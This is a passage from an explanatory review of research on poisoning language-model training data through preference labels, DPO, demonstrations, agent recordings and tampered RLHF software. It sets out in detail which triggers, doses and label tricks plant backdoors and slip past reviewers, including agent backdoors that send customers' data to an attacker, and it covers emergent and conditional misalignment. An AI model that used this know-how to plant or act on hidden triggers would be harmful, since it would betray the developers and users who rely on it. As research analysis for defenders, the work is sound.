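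The quality of the poisoned answers may explain the difference. Sanderson and colleagues replaced each refusal with a full harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr could only promote the worse of two existing answers, which was sometimes harmless. In one pair from Anthropic's data, about how to ambush a politician, one answer is a claim of ignorance and the other is a comment that the question is very serious. Swapping those labels teaches a model almost nothing about obeying harmful requests. An attacker who can write demonstrations therefore has a considerable advantage over one who can only rank answers.

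### What made the attack easier or harder

Running PPO twice over the same data made the attack work at 3% poison, but the backdoor was weaker than after a single pass at 5%, even though SUDO appeared more often (about 2,550 times, compared with 2,130). Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model is trained on. The evidence for this is weak, because the second pass only repeated the same prompts.

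Repeated passes over the data can matter more in other kinds of training. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) examines a method in which a student model generates answers and learns from a teacher model's feedback on them. With more passes, as few as ten poisoned samples could produce a high attack success rate.

Concentrating the poison on one subject also reduced the amount needed. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder, the attack on the chat model worked at a 3% poisoning rate. It was very effective on murder prompts but spread little to other harmful topics, which an attacker with one specific purpose might accept. The narrow attack was less efficient against the reward model at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%. Accuracy on triggered prompts fell to 54.4%, compared with 42.5% when they chose conversations at random.

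The SUDO experiment also simulated an attacker who could identify the conversations in which one answer was much more harmful than the other. Poisoning only these conversations gave no consistent advantage over random poisoning against the reward model. The model's accuracy was higher than with random poisoning at a 0.5% poisoning rate, which is worse for the attacker, but lower at 3%. A real malicious annotator would therefore lose little by poisoning whatever items arrived.

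Six other triggers, ranging from a dollar sign to a long phrase written without spaces, corrupted the reward model about as well as SUDO did. A blocklist of suspicious words is therefore a poor defence, since the attacker can choose almost anything. Training the chat model to be helpful as well as harmless did not affect how far the backdoor spread.

The 7B and 13B models both became vulnerable at about 5%, so model size made no clear difference. But the larger model is less than twice the size of the smaller one, and both are small by current standards, so this comparison is weak evidence about frontier models.

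### Three assumptions behind the 5% figure

Rando and Tramèr assume that the same person writes a prompt and ranks the answers to it, that the developer reuses the prompts for PPO, and that nobody checks the labels for sabotage. They say all three assumptions held in the pipeline Bai and colleagues described. If any of them fails, an attacker may need much more than 5% of the data, or a different method.

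Assigning the writing and the ranking to different people would be a particularly strong protection. Suppose 5% of annotators are hostile and the platform sends each finished prompt to a random person for ranking. About 5% of the prompts would contain SUDO, but honest people would rank 95% of those, so the reward model would learn that the word makes no difference. To succeed, the attackers would need to control roughly half the rankers or find a way to receive one another's prompts.

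Rando and Tramèr explain in a footnote that Bai and colleagues didn't explore this safeguard because they got good results with one annotator per prompt. The safeguard wouldn't stop a hostile ranker from using a trigger that occurs in other people's prompts, such as a company's name, but the ranker couldn't control how often the name came up.

A developer could also block an artificial trigger by having its own staff write new prompts for PPO. SUDO would then never appear during PPO, so the reward model could not reward the chat model for harmful answers to prompts containing it. A common phrase would work better for an attacker because some of the new prompts would also contain it.

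Checking labels is difficult. The developer can't simply delete harmful prompts, because the data is meant to teach the model how to respond to them. But a reviewer who saw the same odd word at the end of many prompts, always with the worse answer preferred, would have good reason to investigate.

The assumption that annotators' work goes unchecked looks the weakest today, because vendors do check it, although they can do so badly, as the Bulba programme shows. The assumption that the same annotator writes the prompt and ranks the answers still holds on some projects. It is unclear whether the leading developers still reuse those prompts for PPO, and annotators would have no easy way to find out.

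The attack also requires the developer to train on human preferences. This has become standard for image generators, for example. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) surveyed 14 of them and found that every model with a public technical report since August 2025 had used RLHF. But as Sanderson and colleagues point out, there are no preference labels to flip when a program checks the answers, as in RLVR.

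### Repeating the attack on newer models

In 2024 the original researchers reused their method for a public contest, planting a different trigger in each of five LLaMA-2 7B models and challenging teams to find them (Rando, Croce and colleagues, *Competition Report*, 2024). To ensure that every backdoor was strong, they poisoned 25% of the data, five times the rate at which the universal backdoor had first appeared. One entrant recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and another trigger except for its final exclamation mark. The two best entries relied on comparing the five models to see which words had changed most, which a developer with only one poisoned model could not do.

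Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, tested SUDO with PPO on two newer but smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They report attack success rates of about 62% at a 1% poisoning rate and 70% at 10%. They poisoned and tested only violent requests, so this is closer to the murder experiment than to a universal backdoor. Their lower poisoning rate of 1% is still well below the 3% that Rando and Tramèr used for murder.

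The trigger accounted for only part of that 62%. Dutta and colleagues also gave the SUDO-poisoned models violent requests that ended with an angry sentence instead of SUDO. At 1% poison, the models gave harmful answers to 42% to 44% of these. The trigger added only about 20 percentage points, assuming the angry sentences themselves had little effect.

The reported rate of harmful answers on normal inputs, 23% to 24% at the same dose, is a poor baseline because only a quarter of those 200 inputs were violent requests without a trigger. The rest were ordinary requests for help. Nearly all the harmful answers could have come from the violent requests, in which case the models were unsafe with or without SUDO.

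Sanderson and colleagues ran a more demanding test on Llama-3 8B and three sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3, again using Anthropic's harmlessness data. Their trigger was the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." Poisoned preference pairs alone had almost no effect after PPO, even when they made up 5% of the data. Poisoned demonstrations alone also failed, because PPO with a clean reward model suppressed the backdoor they planted.

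When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both 2% of the refusal demonstrations and 5% of the preference pairs, the backdoor survived PPO in the larger models but failed completely in the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B. A likely reason for its survival is that the demonstrations made the model more likely to give harmful answers after the trigger, which the corrupted reward model could then reward during PPO.

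In the original experiment, Rando and Tramèr also included the poisoned conversations in supervised fine-tuning, which they say was for simplicity. They state in a footnote that the attack works without this, but Sanderson and colleagues found otherwise in their own setup. This doesn't refute the footnote, because the models, triggers and training settings differed. Still, the 5% threshold may partly reflect poison in both stages.

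When a developer fine-tunes on the chosen answers from its preference data, as Rando and Tramèr did, one annotator's flipped pairs poison both fine-tuning and the preference training that follows. If the developer buys demonstrations and preference pairs separately, an attacker has to tamper with both datasets and use the same trigger in each.

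## Later experiments on preference data: smaller doses and subtler aims

Rando and Tramèr, using PPO, had to poison about 5% of the preference pairs before the SUDO trigger worked on harmful requests in general. Later researchers have looked for attacks that need less poisoned data, and for aims that a safety test would miss, such as making the model praise a company or pad out its answers. Many of them gave their simulated attacker much more power than an annotator would have, such as the ability to see the whole dataset or rewrite answers.

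### Training without a reward model

DPO adjusts the language model to reduce the following loss on each preference pair:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss, and β again controls how far the model may drift.

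The DPO loss comes from the reward model's loss, as Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. Perfect PPO training would make each answer's probability proportional to π₀ × e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score. Rearranging this gives *r* = β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this expression for *r* in the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, since both answers share a prompt and the extra term cancels.

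Suppose the starting model refuses a SUDO prompt 99% of the time and gives one harmful answer the other 1%. An attacker flips the label, so the harmful answer becomes the chosen one. Before training, the loss on this pair is 0.69. Raising the harmful answer to 10% and lowering the refusal to 90% would reduce the loss to 0.58 (with β at 0.1), so training pushes the model in that direction.

This makes the attack easier because every poisoned pair already contains the harmful answer, whereas under PPO the model must first produce one itself.

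DPO still doesn't guarantee that the attack will work. The loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two answers, so training can lower the loss by making the refusal less likely without making the harmful answer common. That may explain the low attack success rates of the DPO models in the BenchDoor experiments.

Dutta and colleagues planted SUDO in Gemma-2B with both DPO and PPO, which allows a fairly direct comparison. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 67.5% under DPO and 62.5% under PPO. With 10% poisoned, it was 68.0% under DPO and 70.1% under PPO. In these tests, which covered only violent requests to a small model, removing the reward model, as DPO does, helped the attacker a little at most.

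### Poisoning 0.5% of the data with selected examples

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, report a much larger difference. They say that 0.5% of the data, or about 212 pairs, was enough to poison a model trained with DPO, whereas PPO needed at least 4%. The PPO figure comes from the SUDO experiment, but the universal backdoor in that experiment appeared at 5%.

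They used the same Anthropic harmlessness data, added a trigger to the prompts and flipped the labels. In one version they poisoned pairs at random. In another they trained a model on the clean data, used it to estimate which pairs would influence training most, and poisoned those. The table gives GPT-4's average harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data.

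| Poisoning rate | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs at random had no more effect than poisoning 0.1%. Random poisoning needed about 4% of the pairs, close to the PPO figure, to match the effect of poisoning a selected 0.5%. The attack therefore needed less poisoned data because the pairs were selected, not just because it targeted DPO. DPO does seem to make selection worthwhile, since Rando and Tramèr gained no consistent advantage with PPO from poisoning the pairs with the clearest difference in harm. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two-stage training protects it against such selection, but they did not test this.

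The 0.5% dose is also near the lowest that worked. After two passes instead of five, the selected pairs scored 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random pairs. In Mistral 7B, raising the dose from 0.5% to 1% nearly tripled the effect, as measured by a clean reward model.

An ordinary annotator could not make the selection, which requires the entire dataset and a model trained on it. The attacker also needs to know which model the developer will train. The most influential 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by only 22%, and those for Llama 2 7B barely overlapped with either. An intruder who copied a vendor's database could make the selection, but would need write access to change the selected pairs.

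Without a trigger, an attacker had to flip the labels on about 25% of the data, or more than 10,000 pairs, to make the model generally harmful, even when choosing which pairs to flip. Pathmanathan and colleagues call this impractical.

### Dose, model size and unseen triggers

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mainly using DPO for training. Their first attack, content injection, aims to make a model mention a chosen name or topic whenever the prompt ends with the trigger "What do you think?" They poisoned 3% of Anthropic's preference data by adding the trigger to the prompt and having a chatbot rewrite the preferred answer to include Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration.

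Their second attack, alignment deterioration, makes a model worse in one respect when the trigger is present. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. In 5% of the pairs, they added the trigger and marked the answer that was worse on one of these qualities as the better one.

Content injection worked much better on some models and subjects than on others. The trigger raised mentions of the four subjects by an average of less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. In Llama-3-8B, mentions rose by 86 points for Trump but only 6 for Tesla. In the second attack, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on an automated scorer's scale, while honesty never fell by more than 12.

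Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 series, the average success of content injection rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In Llama 2, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion. Frontier models are far larger than any of these, so the results show little about them except that size alone is a poor reason for confidence.

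Fu and colleagues also varied the dose from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the number of mentions rose roughly in a straight line with the poisoning rate. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, the fitted line is:

log *f* = 143.37*r* − 7.41

Here *f* is the share of answers that mention Tesla and *r* is the poisoning rate. The share roughly quadruples with each extra percentage point of poison, from 0.06% with none to 0.25% at 1%, 1.1% at 2% and 4.5% at 3%.

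Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour, but their equation suggests a small effect in this case. A dose of 0.1% would raise mentions of Tesla only from 0.06% to 0.07%. The linear relationship also cannot hold at higher doses, since for Trump in the same model it would put mentions above 100% at a dose of about 2.7%.

The choice of trigger mattered at least as much as the dose. With SUDO as the trigger, Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 97 points instead of 6, but with "please" they rose by only 7. An attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because the most effective triggers often look out of place to a reviewer.

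The effect also spread to triggers that were not in the poisoned data. Fu and colleagues labelled every prompt with a year, using 2022 and 2023 for clean pairs and 2024 and 2025 for poisoned ones. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for every year from 2020 to 2023, but 27 for 2024 and 2025. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although neither year had appeared in training. A developer who found and removed the exact trigger phrases might therefore leave related ones working.

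Content injection requires rewriting the preferred answer, so annotators who write or correct answers could carry it out, but those who only choose between answers could not. The second attack suits an annotator who writes prompts and ranks the answers, as in the SUDO experiment. The year trigger would be harder for an annotator to plant unless the developer already adds the date to every prompt, because it relied on labels in the clean prompts too.

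### Favouring a company or a cause

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a model praise or criticise a chosen target without any trigger. Their six targets included Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They had a chatbot write answers that mentioned the target favourably or unfavourably, and added preference pairs that rewarded the desired opinion.

They trained an 11-billion-parameter language model using best-of-N. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the language model then learns to imitate it. They repeated this three times. They counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions were increasing and had reached at least 10% of answers by the end, and 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 favourable cases, the model praised the target in at least 95%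 of its answers.

Such a model would be useless to a real advertiser, because anyone who asked it a few questions would notice that it kept bringing up Coca Cola. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive and suggest limiting it to certain prompts.

They describe the dose as 1–5% of the original data, but this understates the poison in one of the two datasets. The 3,500 pairs they added to it were 1% of the preference data, and 2,000 of the poisoned answers also went into supervised fine-tuning, where they made up about 5% of the demonstrations.

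Those demonstrations helped because the reward model can only pick an answer that the language model has written. The attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model already gave the desired mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. At that rate, a set of 32 answers has a more than 80% chance of including at least one with the mention. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned model's answers, it rarely picked one with the desired mention unless most of them contained it.

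The attacker here writes complete preference pairs and also gets the same answers into the demonstrations. A vendor's administrator could do this, and so could someone who publishes a free dataset that developers download. An annotator would need a project that lets one person both write and rank answers. Buying demonstrations and preference pairs from different suppliers would make this attack harder, as it would Sanderson and colleagues' attack.

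### Longer answers by flipping labels alone

In *RLHFPoison* (2023), Wang, Wu and colleagues changed only labels, the easiest thing for an annotator to alter, to make a model's answers longer. AI companies often charge by the amount of text, so longer answers cost customers more, and no test for harmful content would detect the change.

The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs. They chose pairs in which the longer answer had lost, leaving out those where a flip would most damage the model's safety. After PPO training, LLaMA-7B gave a longer answer than the clean model on 73% of prompts, and its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words). The share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4% to 9.9%.

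Wang and colleagues admit that they assumed access to the entire dataset. Their comparison group is closer to what an annotator could achieve. For that group, they flipped the same number of labels, chosen at random from the pairs in which the shorter answer had been preferred. The model then gave longer answers on 57% of prompts, and harmful answers rose to 13.7%. An annotator could do somewhat better by flipping only close calls, where preferring the longer answer would look like a matter of taste.

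They also tested questions that begin with "How" as a trigger. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one on 70% of these questions, but also on 54% of other prompts, so the trigger controlled the behaviour only partly. In another test, they flipped labels in favour of answers with more exclamation marks. By their measure, the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76%.

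### How few flips an attacker needs

In 2026, Kusaka and colleagues looked for a smaller set of flips that would have the same effect as those chosen by Wang and colleagues' method. This is possible because a large dataset contains many pairs that teach a model nearly the same thing. On Anthropic's data, with 160,800 pairs, the original method flipped about 8,000 labels. For Llama 2 7B trained with DPO, Kusaka and colleagues reduced this by 30%, to about 5,600. The poisoned model's answers were still 87% longer than the clean model's, compared with 108% longer with the original flips. In a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, a similar reduction in flips halved the effect.

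The reduction in flips was only 8–13% on a dataset of about 74,000 pairs, and there was none on one with 3,820. In theory, reducing flips becomes easier as the number of pairs grows relative to the number of features the model uses to judge an answer. Kusaka and colleagues describe their attacker as an annotator who can change only labels, but they also assume that this person can see everyone else's labels and knows how the model represents the answers, information that no ordinary annotator has.

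*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* approaches the same problem mathematically. An honest pair and its flipped version push a reward model's scores in opposite directions, and the strengths of these pushes always add up to 1 (0.12 and 0.88 in the earlier example). In a simplified version of DPO, flipping a given label therefore always changes the total push by the same amount. The attacker then has to find the fewest flips whose effects add up to the desired change.

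Finding the smallest set of flips is very hard in general. In a test with 50 real preference pairs, two algorithms recovered all seven flips that the researchers had chosen in advance as the solution. Seven flips are 14% of this tiny dataset, and the simplified model works with fixed features of the text instead of training a whole language model, so the test doesn't show what dose would work on a real chatbot. The attacker again needs the complete dataset. The paper is more useful to a defender, because it also gives conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can reach its target.

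Theoretical work also addresses whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs or a fixed share of the data. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues calculated how many invented pairs it would take to force a model into a chosen behaviour. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, that number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. If this holds for real models, adding clean data does dilute the poison. But Nika and colleagues studied an attacker who wants to dictate the model's behaviour as a whole, so the result may not apply to a backdoor, which changes behaviour only when its trigger appears.

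### An emotion as the trigger

Dutta and colleagues designed the GREAT attack's backdoor to activate whenever a violent request comes with an angry message, however the user words it. They had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry sentences on subjects ranging from sport to legal disputes. They then attached a varied sample of these to violent requests in Anthropic's data and flipped the labels.

When 1% of the data was poisoned using 100 different sentences, Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests that came with angry sentences that were not in its training data. A model poisoned with SUDO gave harmful answers to 48% of the same requests, so the angry triggers account for perhaps 24 of the 72 percentage points. When 10% was poisoned, the figures were 86% and 51%. The backdoor worked equally well when the angry sentences were about subjects that had not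 appeared in training.

It is less certain that the model was responding to anger. None of the study's three main measures covers violent requests with a calm sentence added, so part of the effect could come from the extra text rather than its tone.

GREAT comes closest to what an ordinary annotator could do. The attacker has to write prompts and rank the answers, but doesn't need to know how the developer will train the model. Dutta and colleagues used software to pick a representative sample of sentences, but when they chose 100 at random, the success rate with 1% of the data poisoned was still 62%. An annotator could write angry messages instead of using the software.

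A reviewer would also find these prompts harder to spot than ones ending in SUDO, because at a 1% dose each sentence appears only about four times, and abusive prompts are normal on a safety project. The labels would still look wrong, because the annotator would keep marking the more harmful answer as better.

### Training software that flips labels

Clean preference pairs can also be poisoned after the developer receives them. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) consider an attacker who tampers with the software that runs RLHF. Many developers use free libraries for this, such as TRL, which has had more than eight million downloads. The altered software searches the developer's preference data for pairs on a topic the attacker has chosen and flips their labels. If it finds none, it works normally, so a developer who tries it on data without that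 topic would see nothing wrong.

Entezami and Naseh tested label flipping on 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's data, a quarter of which their classifier marked as containing hate speech. Flipping the labels on all of those pairs lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. They then used PPO to train three versions of GPT-2, the largest with 762 million parameters. A clean reward model generally gave the poisoned models' answers lower scores, but the pattern varied between models. This is weak evidence about how the attack would affect a modern chatbot, because the models were tiny and up to 25% of the labels were flipped.

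The attacker here is whoever publishes the software or steals a maintainer's credentials, as the hackers did with LiteLLM before the Mercor breach. An annotator has no such access. The same method would work in a vendor's labelling platform, which also handles every pair, but the vendor could then compare the delivered labels with what its annotators remember or recorded elsewhere. When the training software flips the labels, the vendor's records and the developer's stored copy can both be clean, and only inspecting the software or the data as it enters training would reveal the change.

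## Poisoned demonstrations: the 2025 fine-tuning experiments

Annotators who write demonstrations control the whole answer, so they can do more damage per example than annotators who only rank answers. In several experiments, 50 to 100 poisoned demonstrations were enough to plant a backdoor, compared with about 2,130 conversations in the SUDO experiment.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues ran an early version of this attack in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). They fine-tuned T5, an older Google model, on about 5,000 examples of classifying text as positive or negative, or as toxic or harmless. To this data they added between 20 and 400 examples of hostile text that mentioned James Bond, labelled "positive". With enough of these, models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters classified nearly all hostile text about Bond as positive, even on 13 tasks that were not in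 the training data. Their accuracy on other text didn't fall.

Wan and colleagues say in their abstract that 100 examples can give a phrase a consistently negative slant, although their main experiments pushed the phrase towards positive. They also made the attack work with accurate labels, so a reviewer who checked the labels would find nothing wrong. They picked lukewarm but positive texts that repeated the phrase many times and that another model misclassified as negative.

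A hundred poisoned examples were about 2% of the training set. Wan and colleagues didn't test how the result changed with the amount of clean data, so it was unclear whether an attacker needed 100 examples regardless of the training set's size or 2% of the training set.

### Varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the requests ended with a trigger of three Latin-looking words. Each training set paired ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests containing the trigger with harmful answers.

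The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the size of the training set. Souly and colleagues fitted this equation to their Llama results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Here *n* is the total number of examples and *β* is the number of poisoned ones. The table gives the resulting success rates.

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
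|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

By this equation, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The attacker's work hardly changes, even though the poisoning rate falls from 3% to 0.034%.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could produce a different equation. Theirs cannot give a value above 86%, but one model they trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger. That model refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar but incorrect trigger.

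The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Making this model comply with harmful requests took more poisoned examples than it did with Llama, possibly because OpenAI's service trains models differently. In an easier test, the trigger made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The equation they fitted to those results implies only 32 to 37, which is another reason not to rely on it for an exact number.

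The design of the harmful-request experiments also favoured the attacker. The number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples, so half of the harmful requests in every set carried the trigger. To make the sets larger, the researchers added only ordinary instructions. A real safety dataset would contain many more refusals, and these experiments don't show whether that would weaken the attack.

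### The order of the data and the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the model. On GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering it to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. This had a much larger effect than a hundredfold increase in clean data. Developers rarely publish their learning rates, so an attacker would have to guess how many poisoned examples are needed and would be safer supplying several times the minimum.

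The attack worked best on Llama when the researchers shuffled the poisoned examples among the clean data, as a developer normally would. When all of them came at the end, 20 failed but about 100 worked very well. Twenty at the beginning could still plant a backdoor, although poisoned examples placed there usually had little effect by the end of training. The clean training seems to have made new backdoors harder to plant but not to have fully erased old ones. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

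In another experiment, the learning rate fell steadily during training. Poisoned examples shuffled through the data worked about as well as before, but those placed at the end did not, because the last training steps were too small to teach the model much. A vendor's final delivery would therefore be a poor place for an attack if the developer trained on deliveries in order and lowered the learning rate during training.

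### Why a fixed number could be enough

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 they did not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

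A likely reason is that clean data rarely counteracts a backdoor, as with the honest labels in the SUDO experiment. If 100 of 100,000 demonstrations give bad security advice whenever the prompt mentions Larkspur, the other 99,900 do little to reverse what the model learns from them, because they never mention Larkspur.

The number of training steps that include poisoned data may also matter. Each step updates the model once, using one batch of examples. Souly and colleagues found that a model needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch, and they suggest that it has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned examples affect 100 steps if each is in a different batch, but only one step if they are all in the same batch. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data they train on.

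Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and received one that has been obsolete since the 19th century. When they then asked it unrelated questions as Michael, the model answered in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names, the figure rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other users.

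The proposed explanation is a simple regression. Suppose the degree to which the model's answers are old-fashioned is the sum of a weight *a* for bird questions and a weight *b* for the name Michael. The poisoned examples require *a* + *b* = 1. The model can satisfy this with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the name has no effect on other questions. Adding the clean examples requires *a* = 0, so *b* has to be 1. A developer who trained a test model on one vendor's delivery alone might therefore see nothing unusual, and still get a backdoor after mixing that delivery with clean data.

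The attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma-3-4b-it with 100 poisoned examples instead of 600 in a training set of the same size. The 19th-century manner appeared in only 7.7% of answers.

A fixed number of poisoned examples is less likely to be enough for an attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour everywhere. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Whether the models became broadly malicious depended on the fraction of incorrect answers.

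### Poison without harmful answers

Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but call the practical feasibility of this "less well studied". Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, assume this kind of attacker, such as a contractor or annotator who can add a few demonstrations but knows nothing about the training.

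In one 2025 experiment, researchers poisoned fine-tuning data by adding a one-word trigger to harmful requests and answering each with only the word "Sure". The data contained no harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. With about 50 poisoned examples, the models began nearly every triggered answer with "Sure" and often went on to give the harmful information. The attack success rate reached about 80%, and on average it was five times as high with the trigger as without it.

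GPT-3.5 usually wrote "Sure" and stopped. The attack relies on the model having harmful knowledge that its safety training only loosely suppresses, so better safety training may block it even if the model learns the trigger.

A filter that looks for harmful answers would miss this poison, but a human reviewer might catch it, since the guidelines for a safety project would normally call for a refusal and "Sure" is a strange reply to a dangerous request. Like the other researchers here, Tan and colleagues added the poison themselves, so their results don't show how much of it would get past a vendor's reviewers.

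A dialect can also act as a trigger. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic, stereotyped answers. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 40 examples, a small Llama model's answers became markedly more toxic for prompts in that dialect but changed much less for prompts in standard English. Unlike "Sure", the poisoned answers would look wrong to any reviewer who read them.

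### Demonstrations for agents

Agents learn from recordings of completed tasks, which show what the agent saw and did at every step. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who poses as a data provider and sells poisoned recordings. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 4,000 recordings of an agent handling retail customers' requests. In the poisoned recordings, the agent sent the customer's details to the attacker's server as soon as a trigger appeared in a tool call.

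| Poisoned recordings | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 80 | 1% |
| 100 | 97% |

The threshold is so sharp that an attacker who stopped at 80 would have achieved almost nothing. The poisoned models completed about as many tasks as models trained on clean data, so a developer who measured only task success would not have noticed the attack.

For agents that browse the web, the researchers poisoned part of a set of about 45,000 examples. The attack first had some effect at 225 poisoned examples and succeeded 99% of the time at 454. This is several times the number that worked in the retail experiment, but the tasks and data also differed, so the larger dataset may not be the reason.

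Larger models were no more resistant to the attack. With 200 poisoned retail recordings, it succeeded 47% of the time on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly always on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The choice of trigger mattered more than model size. In the browsing experiment, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger in natural language worked 98% of the time, compared with 8% for a string of random-looking codes. But users and websites are more likely to produce a natural-language trigger by accident and expose the backdoor.

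Coding agents were harder to poison. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models in *Kerkoporta* to take a harmful action when a trigger appeared in the files or output the models were reading. At the lowest ratio they report, one poisoned demonstration for every four clean ones, the attack succeeded 33% to 63% of the time on unfamiliar software projects. At one for every two, it succeeded 84% to 95% of the time.

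The attacker in these experiments also controlled the whole training process and published the finished model, so a contractor would have far less influence. The poisoned demonstrations included written reasoning in which the agent noted the trigger and decided to act on it. Without that reasoning, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. A reviewer who read such a demonstration would see the attack described in plain words.

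### Insecure code from contractors

A contractor who writes bad code could plant a backdoor without choosing a trigger. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure answers, for instance praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. They also found that further training on about 200 good examples removed the effect of the insecure code in their tests.

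Those tests may have missed some of the damage. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them general questions. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, the models rarely gave malicious answers. But when the researchers asked the same questions and requested answers formatted as Python code, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave malicious answers 22% of the time (GPT-4o) and 31% of the time (GPT-4.1). Some of the effect remained when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

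Training the models on good conversations afterwards did not fix the problem either. After 10,000 such conversations, they could pass the standard tests and still give malicious answers to prompts that resembled code. The clean data had taught them to behave well in ordinary conversation, and the coding format had become an accidental trigger.

This is a less precise tool for an attacker than a secret phrase, and 5% of a large dataset is far more than 50 examples. But the contractor doesn't need to control the prompts and can explain each bad answer as a mistake. Insecure code often runs correctly, so a vendor that only checks whether code works would accept it.

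### Whether a backdoor survives later training

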